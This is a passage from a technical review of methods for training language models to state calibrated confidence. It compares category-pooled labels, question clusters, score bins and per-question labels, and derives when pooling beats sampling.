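The stopping rule also differed. Lin and colleagues had a way to stop training on pooled labels before the model overfitted, but they could not use it with binary labels. They think the indirect logit probably did badly on Multi-answer because overfitting was hard to avoid. A clean test of granularity would change only the averaging and keep the output format and stopping rule the same.

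### Early stopping

The method relies on the difference between the label and the outcome. Lin and colleagues explain this with a sub-task of two questions, of which the model answers one correctly, so both are labeled 50%. If the model states 100% confidence in the right answer and 0% in the wrong one, its Brier score is a perfect 0, but it misses both labels by 50 points. Training then pushes both statements toward 50%, where the Brier score is 0.25, so past a certain point, fitting the labels more closely worsens the score.

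In their training run, the fit to the pooled labels kept improving while the per-answer error on the same training questions leveled off or rose. They therefore stopped after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples, or about 25 per sub-task. They chose this point using only the training questions, and further training did not improve calibration on the two test sets either.

A short calculation shows what the model was losing. Let c be the stated confidence, y the grade of the answer (1 or 0) and p̂ the pooled label. For the 100 questions of a sub-task,

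mean of (c − y)² = p̂(1 − p̂) + mean of (c − p̂)² − 2 × covariance of c and y

The left side is the per-answer error. On the right, the grades fix the first term, and the second measures how far the model's confidence is from the labels. The covariance is positive if the model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones within the sub-task. If the distance from the labels shrinks and the per-answer error doesn't, the covariance must have fallen. In the example with two questions, it falls from 0.25 to 0.

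At least when fit is measured by squared error, GPT-3 started with some ability to separate right from wrong answers within a category, and further training on the pooled labels eroded it. Pooled labels don't reward a model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones in the same category, so any such ability must come from what the model could already do, or from patterns it learned across categories and applied within them.

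Early stopping also means that the successful model did not learn from category averages alone. The stopping rule compares the stated confidence with the grade of each individual answer, which is the information in a binary label. The rule can't work the same way for the indirect logit, because its training target is that same grade. A model that memorizes which training answers were correct keeps improving on both the training target and the stopping measure. Held-out Add-subtract questions could have provided a stopping signal for either kind of label.

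### What GPT-3 learned from the labels

A model could fit category labels with a crude rule, such as giving lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this possibility, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same pooled labels. Its inputs were hand-made difficulty features (the number of digits, the operator and the number format), which are essentially the features that define the sub-tasks.

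| Method | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with written words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Regression on difficulty features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

GPT-3 did better than the regression, but its Brier score on Multi-answer was only 0.7 points lower. The comparison used the version of GPT-3 that states its confidence with one of five words. The version that states a number would have had a larger advantage on Multi-answer (22.0 against the regression's 29.7) and a smaller one on Multiply-divide (15.5 against 17.7).

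The regression is at a disadvantage on both test sets. It can't learn how much harder division is than addition, because Add-subtract contains no division, whereas GPT-3's original training did. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 did more than count digits. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 could judge the difficulty of individual questions, because a model that recognized only the difficulty of each new kind of task could also beat the regression.

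Lin and colleagues think that GPT-3 mainly learned to express knowledge it already had. Their evidence includes the linear probe in the table, a simple model that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, to predict whether each answer was correct. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 trained to judge similarity of meaning. On Multiply-divide, the probe predicted correctness better than the difficulty features did.

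Lin and colleagues also put examples with pooled labels in the prompt without any fine-tuning. With 50 examples, newly drawn for each test question, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples can cover fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks, and they cover none of the test tasks, so the model can hardly have learned the difficulty of arithmetic from them. The examples may be enough to show it what the number after "Confidence:" is supposed to mean. Lin and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

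Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the fine-tuned GPT-3 states a value such as 96% only if that exact value occurred in training. This fits a loss that treats each percentage as a separate string. It is a particular problem for pooled labels, since each category contributes only one value. The 109 sub-tasks could supply at most 101 different whole-number percentages, and they supplied fewer distinct values at the high end because GPT-3's accuracy on many sub-tasks was close to zero.

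The gap in the scale became serious when Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide, where labels above 50% were rare, because most of the Multi-answer sub-tasks needed such labels. The calibration error on Multi-answer was 40.7 points when the model stated its confidence in numbers, slightly worse than the constant baseline's 39.5, and 30.2 when it used five words. The choice of training categories therefore also determines which confidence values the model can state, and a model trained without easy categories does not learn to state high ones.

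### Category labels since 2022

Later researchers also trained models to state their confidence, but mostly without category labels. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, call training on category labels "group-based calibration training" and object that the examples in a group are not all equal. *ConfTuner* calls the assumption of equal uncertainty within a category "an unrealistic premise". Lin and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness themselves.

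Xu and colleagues computed a label for each question instead of each category. They grouped the 100 responses to each HotpotQA question by meaning and used the share of responses in the correct answer's group as the label, rounded to a scale from 1 to 10. This took nine million responses for the whole training set, compared with about 10,000 for Lin and colleagues. They also discarded every question for which none of the responses they checked was correct, so this stage leaves out the questions the model should be least confident about.

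Xu and colleagues report that even with the finer labels, supervised training tended to produce uniform confidence, which was too low for correct responses and too high for incorrect ones. They therefore added reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward based on a binary label for whether each response was correct.

One later comparison covers a wider range of questions. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-ran the method of Lin and colleagues as a baseline on three open models and six collections of questions, including trivia, common sense and competition mathematics. It grouped the questions into clusters and gave each cluster one confidence value. The AUROC ranged from 56.7 to 66.4 on a scale of 100, and the ECE from 22.1 to 42.7 points.

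Han and colleagues also tested P(IK), the predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on repeated answers to each question. P(IK) had a higher AUROC than the pooled labels in all 18 combinations of model and question collection, averaging 68.3 against 61.0. Its average ECE was also lower, at 21.2 points against 29.4. We would expect this if pooling the labels hid useful differences between questions. But P(IK) gives its prediction through an extra output instead of text, and Han and colleagues say little about how they formed the clusters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity either.

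The need for clusters suggests a practical reason why category labels didn't spread. Arithmetic comes with ready-made categories that predict difficulty fairly well, since longer numbers are usually harder. Trivia questions have no equivalent of digit count, and their subject may be a poor predictor of whether a model knows the answer, so the trainer has to compute the groups from data or label each question separately. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, cites Lin and colleagues for the idea of stated confidence but defines the target as accuracy over repeated samples of the same question.

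Researchers still use categories to measure confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) sorts multiple-choice questions by subject and level, such as high-school physics or college chemistry, and asks a model for its confidence about a set of ten questions without asking for the answers. A category's accuracy is a sensible target here because the model is rating the whole set. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024), like related work, requires confidence scores to be calibrated within each group of questions as well as overall. It uses the groups to check the scores, and two questions in the same group can still have different scores.

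## What changes when groups are built from question embeddings or confidence scores?

When questions have no ready-made categories, a program can group either questions with similar text or answers with similar confidence scores.

### Clusters of similar questions

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, grouped questions by their text. They named the method APRICOT, for "auxiliary prediction of confidence targets". It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second, much smaller model to predict how likely each answer is to be correct, so it also works for commercial models that return nothing but text. The method has four steps:

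1. The language model answers each training question, and a script compares the answer with the reference answer.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each question. Questions with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar embeddings. Every question in a cluster gets the cluster's accuracy as its label.
4. The smaller model, DeBERTaV3, reads a question together with the answer and learns to predict the label under a squared-error loss.

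The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds regions where many points lie close together. The textbook chapter *20.5 HDBSCAN* compares these regions to islands in a rising ocean, where large islands can split into smaller ones and low-lying land disappears. The algorithm determines the number of clusters itself and leaves isolated points unclustered. Ulmer and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to three, which in preliminary tests gave the best balance between similar questions within clusters and varied labels across them.

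They tested the method on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and on GPT-3.5. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and CoQA, which contains conversations about passages of text. They used 12,000 training and 1,500 test questions from each. For comparison, they trained the smaller model on a binary label for each answer.

| Language model and test set | Accuracy | Brier score: binary | Brier score: cluster | ECE: binary | ECE: cluster | AUROC: binary | AUROC: cluster |
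|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 44% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Cluster labels gave better calibration in all four cases, but they produced a sizeable gain in discrimination only for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. Even there the Brier scores are unimpressive, since a constant confidence of 85% would score 0.13, between the two methods' scores.

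The two versions also differed in their loss. For binary labels, Ulmer and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss with weights that make right and wrong answers count equally in total. This distorts the predicted probabilities. If the language model's training accuracy is a, the weighted loss for a question with probability p is lowest at

c = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With a = 0.85, a question with p = 0.85 gets a confidence of 50%. So if GPT-3.5 was about as accurate on the training questions as on the test questions, the weights could explain the whole difference in ECE on TriviaQA. They can't explain all of the difference on CoQA, where both models were right about half the time, because there the weights shift a confidence by at most 6 points and the binary version had ECEs of 13 and 16 points. Overfitting is a plausible cause of the rest, since a model that memorizes binary labels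 learns to predict values near 0 and 1.

The formula preserves the order of the probabilities, so the weights should matter much less for AUROC. The two kinds of label had nearly equal AUROC in three of the four cases.

### What the questions in a cluster share

Ulmer and colleagues expected good clusters to correspond roughly to question categories. Some of their examples look uniform. One cluster contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint, and a model that knows one answer can probably work out the others. Another cluster contains a question about the number of colors in the rainbow and one about which part of the eye has 137 million light-sensitive cells per square inch. Both are about light and color, but the first is much easier.

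The questions within each CoQA cluster share even less. One cluster consists of "Did she have children?" and three close variants, presumably about different people in different passages. The difficulty of such a question depends on the passage, which can't be identified from the question's wording. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), which uses groups to correct existing scores, makes the same point more generally, that clusters help to the extent that they correlate with the model's errors.

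The text of a question carries some information about its difficulty. When Ulmer and colleagues showed the smaller model only the questions, without the answers, its AUROC was still between 0.70 and 0.74 in all four cases. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) points out that this could help systems that pass questions between a small and a large model, because they could estimate confidence before running either.

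Adding the answer raised three of the four AUROC values by about 0.10, and it hardly changed the value for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. This is surprising at first, because the label is the same for every question in a cluster, whether the model answered it correctly or not. The size of the clusters offers an explanation. Most of them contain only three questions, and for a cluster of n questions,

label = (1/n) × the answer's own grade + (1 − 1/n) × the average grade of the other answers

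With n = 3, the answer's own binary label makes up a third of its APRICOT label, so a right answer's label is at least 33% and a wrong answer's is at most 67%. In Lin and colleagues' categories of 100 questions, that weight was only 1%. APRICOT's labels are therefore closer to mixed labels, with two neighboring questions in place of repeated samples, and training on them directly rewards the smaller model for using the answer.

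Small clusters also make the labels noisy. With three graded answers, the standard error is 29 points when the cluster's true accuracy is 50%. Vicuna's labels are mostly near 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, the only possible values for three questions. Random groups of three would show a similar variety of labels, which Ulmer and colleagues take as a sign that the clusters differ in difficulty. If Vicuna answered every question correctly with probability 0.58, random groups would get these four labels in 7%, 31%, 42% and 20% of cases. GPT-3.5's accuracy is 85%, so chance alone would give 61% of random groups a label of 100%.

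Ulmer and colleagues cite a proof that the calibration error of a nearest-neighbor predictor approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Twelve thousand trivia questions are far from that limit if the typical question has only two close neighbors. Raising the minimum cluster size would make the labels more stable, but it would also group questions that are less similar and leave more questions without a cluster.

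Questions that fit no cluster also need a label. A trainer can drop them, but this removes the unusual questions from the training set. Giving each one a binary label keeps them, but the training set then mixes two kinds of label. Many programs give all these questions the same cluster number, so a careless trainer could treat them as one large cluster and give them all the same label, even though they aren't similar to each other.

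### Later results for cluster labels

A larger comparison mostly favored binary labels. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models with four prompt styles on four question sets. It compared APRICOT with a small BERT model trained to predict whether each answer was correct.

Their detailed results for one collection, Natural Questions, cover five large language models. Binary labels gave a lower Brier score than APRICOT in at least 17 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt, and a lower ECE in at least 14. But with the few-shot prompt, which shows the language model some solved examples before the question, APRICOT had the lower ECE for four of the five models. Ulmer and colleagues also put solved examples in their TriviaQA prompts, so the two papers' calibration results agree where their set-ups are most alike.

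Two other differences may explain the reversal elsewhere. Xia and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss for binary labels without class weights, which removes the distortion described above. They also had only about 2,000 training questions from most collections, so each question had fewer close neighbors. Ulmer and colleagues recommend binary labels when there are too few questions to form good clusters. Both comparisons varied more than the labels, and Xia and colleagues found that no method was consistently best across models, datasets and prompts.

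### Bins of similar confidence

The model's own behavior can supply the groups instead. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, first measure how often the model gives each answer and then check how often answers with that frequency are correct. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample many answers to each question, usually 100, and merge those that differ only in form, such as capitalization. The score of an answer is its share of the samples.
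2. Fit a map from scores to accuracy on graded questions that the model has not seen in training.
3. Apply the map to each answer and turn the result into one of five verbal levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". Each level covers 20 percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the model to write its answer followed by the verbal level.

The map comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. The method sorts the answers by score and merges neighboring groups whenever the group with the lower scores has the higher accuracy. The result is a step function. The height of each step is the accuracy of the answers in that group, so it serves as a pooled label for answers with similar scores.

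The question "47 x 83" from the invented category shows how this differs from the other labels. Suppose that, in 100 samples, the model gives the right answer, 3901, 20 times and one wrong answer another 20 times. The other 60 samples are wrong answers that each occur once or twice. The per-question label would be 20% for all 100 samples. The new method gives 3901 and the common wrong answer a score of 0.20 each, and gives the other answers scores close to 0.

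If all 80 hard questions follow this pattern, half of the answers with a score of 0.20 are correct, so these answers get a label of 50%. The scattered answers are all wrong and get 0%. For "10 x 10", the right answer has a score of 0.95 and gets 100%, while the rare wrong answers get 0%. Only the answers labeled 50% add to the Brier score, which is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08. The exact question-level probabilities give a Brier score of 0.1375, and the category label gives 0.2275.

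The bins separate easy questions from hard ones because the model's answers to the hard ones vary more, so nobody had to know in advance what makes a multiplication easy. The bins also separate some right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Results of Uncertainty Distillation

Hager and colleagues tested the method on Llama with 3 billion parameters and Ministral with 8 billion. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations. Both tests are multiple-choice, so merging equivalent answers was easy. They used 20,000 questions from each test to fit the map and fine-tune the model, which required sampling two million answers per test. Sampling for SocialIQA took 350 hours on A100 graphics processors, whereas fine-tuning a model took three hours on two A100s.

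The table compares AUROC for Uncertainty Distillation, for a prompt that simply asks the model for its confidence, and for two other baselines. Token probability is the average probability of the answer's tokens, adjusted with its own isotonic map. Semantic clustering draws 20 samples for each test question and groups them by meaning. (It clusters answers to one question, while APRICOT clusters different questions.)

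| Model and test set | Uncertainty Distillation | Prompt | Token probability | Semantic clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.587 | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.644 | 0.646 |
| Ministral, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.603 |
| Llama, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.545 | 0.531 | 0.601 |

The trained models had the highest AUROC in every case, with a single generated answer per test question. The confidence levels were also useful for filtering answers. Llama answered 65% of the SocialIQA questions correctly overall and 83% of those where it stated "high" or "very high" confidence. With the prompt alone, Llama's answers at the lowest confidence level were more accurate (68%) than those at the highest (65%).

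Hager and colleagues didn't report ECE, because verbal levels have no obvious numerical value. They also had no baseline that learned to write binary or per-question labels. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works, but not that score-based groups are better than others.

In a more informative test, they skipped the map and turned the raw scores directly into verbal levels, and Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA fell from 0.784 to 0.680. This is surprising because the map never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two scores. The drop probably comes from sorting the scores into five fixed levels. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.85 are correct 55% of the time and answers with a score of 0.98 are correct 85% of the time. Both would be "very high" without the map, which lowers the first to "medium" and leaves the second unchanged, so the training data distinguish between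 them.

The map made almost no difference for two smaller models whose scores already matched their accuracy (0.804 against 0.800 for one, and 0.751 with or without it for the other). Some training methods skip the map, including the one in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), which sets the target confidence by the consistency of the sampled answers. Hager and colleagues' result suggests that this is safe only if the model is about as accurate as it is consistent.

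Hager and colleagues also varied the number of samples per question on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Using too few samples lowered the AUROC considerably, but the gains from adding more became small as the number grew, and they settled on 1,000 for their smaller models. They used five levels throughout, so they did not test whether three or ten would have worked better.

The size of the levels helps explain why the number of samples matters. With 100 samples, a score has a standard error of at most 5 points, a quarter of a level. With ten samples, it can be 16 points, almost a whole level. This noise doesn't make the labels wrong on average, because Hager and colleagues fit the map to the noisy scores, so a label still gives the accuracy of answers with the same observed score. But the noise mixes stronger and weaker answers in each bin, which pulls the labels toward the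 overall average.

### Wrong answers in the training data

Hager and colleagues train on the text of the answer as well as the confidence statement, so every wrong answer they include also trains the model to answer wrongly. They always include the correct answer if the model produced it, and they limit the number of wrong ones per question. For Instruct-T5, going from no wrong answers to three raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 53% to 45%. In the main experiments, they allowed at most one wrong answer per question.

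Training can avoid this trade-off by leaving the text of wrong answers out of the loss, as the methods of Jang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do.

Leaving out too many low-confidence examples can make training fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) trained a small Gemma model on labels from ten samples per question. In the first version, a filter left almost nothing but high-confidence labels, and the model did not learn to recognize its errors. After training on all 2,000 questions without the filter, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than its token probabilities did. However, the model stated only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points. For 84.6% of the training questions, the ten samples were either all correct or all wrong, so there were few intermediate labels.

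### The limits of the score

An isotonic map can give neighboring scores the same label, but it can't reverse the order of any two scores. The right answer and the common wrong answer to "47 x 83" have the same score, so they get the same label however many samples the trainer draws. A mistake the model makes in 95 of 100 samples is even harder to detect, because it shares a bin with the model's most reliable answers. *Position* argues that a model judging its own answer measures how close the answer is to the center of its existing beliefs, not whether the answer is true. The map adds information about correctness, but only as an average over each bin.

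A better score therefore makes better bins, and it can come from one answer per question instead of repeated sampling. *GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025) trains a linear probe on binary labels to predict from the language model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. It then sorts the answers into bins of equal width by the probe's score and labels each answer with the accuracy of its bin.

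A probe gives overconfident scores to the answers it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the training data into several parts and score each part with a probe trained on the others. They then fine-tune the language model to express the label as the probability of a special token rather than as a written number.

They compared their method with APRICOT and ActCab. ActCab is an earlier method that introduced the binning procedure and uses a linear probe as its final predictor. The table gives averages over three language models and two question sets, with all measures multiplied by 100.

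| Method | Groups behind the labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | Clusters of similar questions | 10.7 | 18.6 | 77.1 |
| ActCab | Bins of probe scores | 8.4 | 21.8 | 65.4 |
| GrACE | Bins of probe scores | 6.8 | 16.1 | 82.1 |

GrACE did best on all three measures, but ActCab, with the same kind of label, had a much lower AUROC than APRICOT, so the type of group alone doesn't determine how well a method performs. GrACE trains only a small set of added weights and the embedding of the special token, but its confidence comes from the language model's internal activations, while APRICOT's smaller model takes only text as input. On TriviaQA with one Llama model, ActCab had the lowest ECE of all the methods because it gave most answers a confidence near 50%, so its scores gave little information about any particular answer.

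Bins of confidence scores are usually much larger than clusters, so noise in their accuracy is a smaller problem. A bin of 1,000 independent answers has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and each answer's own grade hardly affects its label. Bins at the ends of the scale are noisier if they contain few answers.

### Held-out data that differ from the data in use

Both kinds of group depend on the questions that supplied the grades. Zhang and colleagues trained each method on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, a collection of science questions, and then did the reverse. APRICOT's AUROC fell by 16.0% on average and GrACE's by 3.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute APRICOT's drop to its reliance on the meaning of the questions. Learning which trivia subjects are hard is of little use to a model when the subjects change, whereas signs of doubt in the language model's activations may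 look the same in any subject. The methods also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show that this explanation is the right one.

The accuracy that corresponds to a given score can also differ between sets of questions, even if higher scores still indicate more accurate answers within each set. An answer that the model gives in 90% of samples might be correct 85% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. A map from scores to accuracy fitted to the easy questions would then teach the model to be overconfident on the hard ones. AUROC within either set would not show this, because it measures only how well the scores rank answers.

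Questions already in the language model's training data cause a similar problem, because the model may be more accurate and consistent on them than on new ones. Hager and colleagues tested this with two related models on 15 tasks. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on the questions used to fit the map, while Instruct-T5 had not been trained on any of the tasks. For Instruct-T5, Uncertainty Distillation had an AUROC of 0.751, against 0.667 for token probabilities. For FLAN-T5, it did slightly worse than token probabilities (0.873 against 0.892), and skipping the map raised its AUROC to 0.883. Trainers of recent models rarely know which public questions were in the original training data, so they can't easily tell which case applies to them.

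Fine-tuning can also make the held-out accuracies out of date. In Hager and colleagues' experiment on SQuAD, the fine-tuned model answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for the model used in the token-probability baseline. Labels that were right for the more accurate model are, on average, too high for the fine-tuned model.

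## How many samples does each kind of label need, and when does pooling win?

A per-question label can differ from the question's true probability by chance, because the trainer grades only k answers, while a pooled label can be off because the question is easier or harder than the rest of its group. Sampling more answers to each question reduces the chance error but not the error from pooling, so with enough samples the per-question label becomes more accurate than the pooled one. The more the questions in a group differ in difficulty, the fewer samples this takes.

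### The break-even point

Suppose that the question-level probabilities p in a large group have mean m and variance V. Then m is the group's accuracy and V is its between-question variance. The mean squared distance between a label and p is

- for a per-question label from k samples: E[p(1 − p)] / k
- for a pooled label: V

where E means the average over the group's questions. One answer to a randomly chosen question is correct with probability m, so its grade has variance m(1 − m). This variance is the sum of a part within questions and a part between them:

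m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + V

Setting the two errors equal and substituting for E[p(1 − p)] gives the break-even number of samples:

k* = m(1 − m)/V − 1

On average, the pooled label is closer to p when there are fewer than k* samples per question, and the per-question label is closer when there are more. This formula follows from the definitions rather than from experiments. It assumes that the samples are independent and that the group is large enough for its measured accuracy to have almost no noise, and it compares only the labels, not the models trained on them.

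| Group | Accuracy m | Variance V | k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented category (20 easy questions, 80 hard) | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| The cluster of 20 easy and 20 hard questions | 0.575 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| A uniform group, with p mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 24 |
| The 80 hard questions alone | 0.20 | 0 | no limit |
| Any group under greedy decoding | m | m(1 − m) | 0 |

In the invented category, a label from one sample has a mean squared error of 0.1375, and a label from two samples has an error of 0.069. The category label's error is 0.09, so two samples per question are enough to get a lower error than the category label. In the uniform group, the trainer needs more than 24 samples per question to do so.

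The cluster is smaller than the category but has a lower k*, because its even mix of easy and hard questions varies more in accuracy than the category's mix, which is 80% hard. Finer groups help only if they separate the easy questions from the hard ones. If they separate them perfectly, per-question labels add no information, and pooling wins at any number of samples.

Small clusters also bring back some of the sampling noise. If a group contains n questions with one graded answer each, the expected error of its label is

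V(1 − 1/n) + E[p(1 − p)]/n

where V is now the variance among questions of the kind in that cluster. Random groups of three from the invented category would have an error of 0.106, which is worse than the 0.09 of the whole category. Clusters of three, the most common size in the work of Ulmer and colleagues, would have to remove about a quarter of the between-question variance before their labels were as good as the category's.

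### Shrinking a label toward its group

A trainer doesn't have to choose between the two labels. If s is the share of the k sampled answers that were correct, a weighted average is

label = w × s + (1 − w) × m

The sampling noise in s is unrelated to whether the question is easy or hard for its group, so the two errors add without a cross term:

error = w² × E[p(1 − p)]/k + (1 − w)² × V

The error is lowest at w = k/(k + k*), where it equals V × k*/(k + k*), which is smaller than the error of either label alone. This weighting has the same effect as adding k* answers with accuracy m. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and actuaries use the same weight to combine one customer's claims record with the average for similar customers.

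The table shows the mean squared errors. The pooled label has an error of 0.090 in the invented category and 0.010 in the uniform group, whatever the value of k.

| k | Category: weight on s | Category: per-question label | Category: combined label | Uniform group: weight on s | Uniform group: per-question label | Uniform group: combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.138 | 0.054 | 0.04 | 0.240 | 0.010 |
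| 2 | 0.57 | 0.069 | 0.039 | 0.08 | 0.120 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.17 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.29 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.68 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

If the model answers a question from the invented category correctly five times out of five, the combined label is 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0.35 ≈ 0.85. If all five answers are wrong, the label is about 0.08.

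The combined label is the exact best estimate under the beta-binomial model, in which the probabilities in the group follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For this distribution, m = α/(α + β) and V = m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), so k* = α + β. After the trainer sees c correct answers out of k, the expected value of p is (α + c)/(α + β + k), which is the weighted average above.

Real groups may not follow a beta distribution, and the invented category doesn't, because it contains only two kinds of question. A question with five correct answers out of five is almost certainly an easy one, so the best estimate for it is 0.95. The raw label of 1 is closer to that than the combined label of 0.85. The combined label still has the lower error on average, because it does better on the hard questions.

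The exact weight matters little. With five samples in the invented category, any weight between 0.6 and 0.9 gives an error below 0.025, compared with 0.021 for the best weight, so a rough estimate of k* is good enough.

Shrinkage has a drawback when the loss already averages over many examples. The combined label is too low on average for easy questions and too high for hard ones. If a model learned to recognize the easy questions in the category, their combined labels would average 0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.35 ≈ 0.81, and training with a proper scoring rule would lead it to state 81% instead of 95%. With raw per-question labels, it would learn to state 95% however few samples each label used. Shrinkage is most useful when the model is likely to memorize individual labels.

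A mixed label makes a similar compromise for a single answer, moving its grade toward the share of answers to the same question that are correct. Wang and colleagues show that, with equal weights, its variance is 32.5% of a binary label's at k = 10 and 26.5% at k = 50. More samples can't bring it below 25%, because the method deliberately keeps a gap between the labels of right and wrong answers. Going from 10 to 50 samples therefore reduces a mixed label's variance only slightly, but cuts a per-question label's variance by a factor of five.

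### Two samples and a second signal

Combining a few samples with another source of information also works when a model is answering questions. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks without further training. They sampled several responses per question, took the majority answer, and measured confidence in that answer in three ways: the share of responses that agreed with it, the average confidence those responses stated, and the mean of these two measures. The table gives AUROC on a 100-point scale.

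| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Science and engineering | 73.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

Del and colleagues found that two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either signal alone, and that almost any weighting of the two gave nearly the same AUROC. The average for mathematics is less certain than it looks, because one of its three tasks has only 60 problems, but the same pattern holds for the two larger tasks.

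This experiment measured agreement rather than correctness, and tested only how well the signals rank answers, so it can't show how many samples a training label needs. But it suggests that trainers of reasoning models should look for a second source of information before generating many more samples, since each sample requires another long chain of reasoning.

### Estimating k* from real answers

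A trainer with one graded answer per question cannot estimate k*. The grades have variance m(1 − m) whether the questions are all alike or completely different. Two answers per question are enough. The two grades differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so if D is the share of questions on which they differ,

E[p(1 − p)] = D/2 and V = m(1 − m) − D/2

In the invented category, D would be 27.5%. With a pair of answers to each of 400 questions, the estimate of k* would typically fall between about 1.3 and 1.9, which is precise enough to choose a weight.

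With k answers per question, the estimate of E[p(1 − p)] is the average of s(1 − s) multiplied by k/(k − 1). This makes it possible to estimate k* roughly for the mathematics problems of Wang and colleagues. With 61% of their 50-sample labels at exactly 0 or 1, about 61% of the questions contribute nothing to the average. The other 39% contribute at most 0.25 each:

E[p(1 − p)] ≤ 0.39 × 0.25 × 50/49 ≈ 0.10

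The original model's accuracy on held-out problems from the same source also happened to be 61%, so m(1 − m) is about 0.24. This means V is at least 0.14 and k* is at most 0.7. If the probabilities of the other 39% were spread evenly between 0 and 1, k* would be about 0.4.

A single graded answer is therefore a more accurate label for one of these problems than the accuracy of the whole collection. The inputs are approximate, since the 61% is a share of labels instead of questions and the accuracy was measured at a lower sampling temperature. But the upper limit on k* stays below 1 for any accuracy between 50% and 70%.

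Better groups would have a higher k*. But a pooled label would match ten samples per question on these problems only if the groups removed about 96% of the between-question variance, assuming the even spread above. Question text is unlikely to predict difficulty that well, since Ulmer and colleagues' smaller model achieved only moderate discrimination from it.

Cacioli's trivia questions were even more sharply divided. For 84.6% of them, the model's ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong. If accuracy were 50%, k* would be 0.2 or less. Pooling is more likely to win on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, if the trainer can identify a group of them with similar success rates.

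### Sample sizes for groups and bins

Lin and colleagues' category labels had a standard error of at most 5 points, because each used 100 graded answers. At this precision, a training set of 10,000 questions in 100 groups requires 10,000 answers for pooled labels and a million for per-question labels. But pooled labels estimate only the group's accuracy, so in the invented category they would still typically be √0.09, or 30 points, away from a question's own probability.

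A standard error of 5 points leaves a fair chance of a larger error. *Combining Priors with Experience* (2024) uses a stricter standard for histogram binning, the method that sorts answers into bins by score and gives each bin its measured accuracy. For an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality requires

ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

answers in each bin, whatever the true accuracy. With ε and δ both equal to 0.05, this is about 600 answers per bin, or 6,000 for ten bins. The formula covers errors in one direction only, and covering both raises the figure to about 740 per bin.

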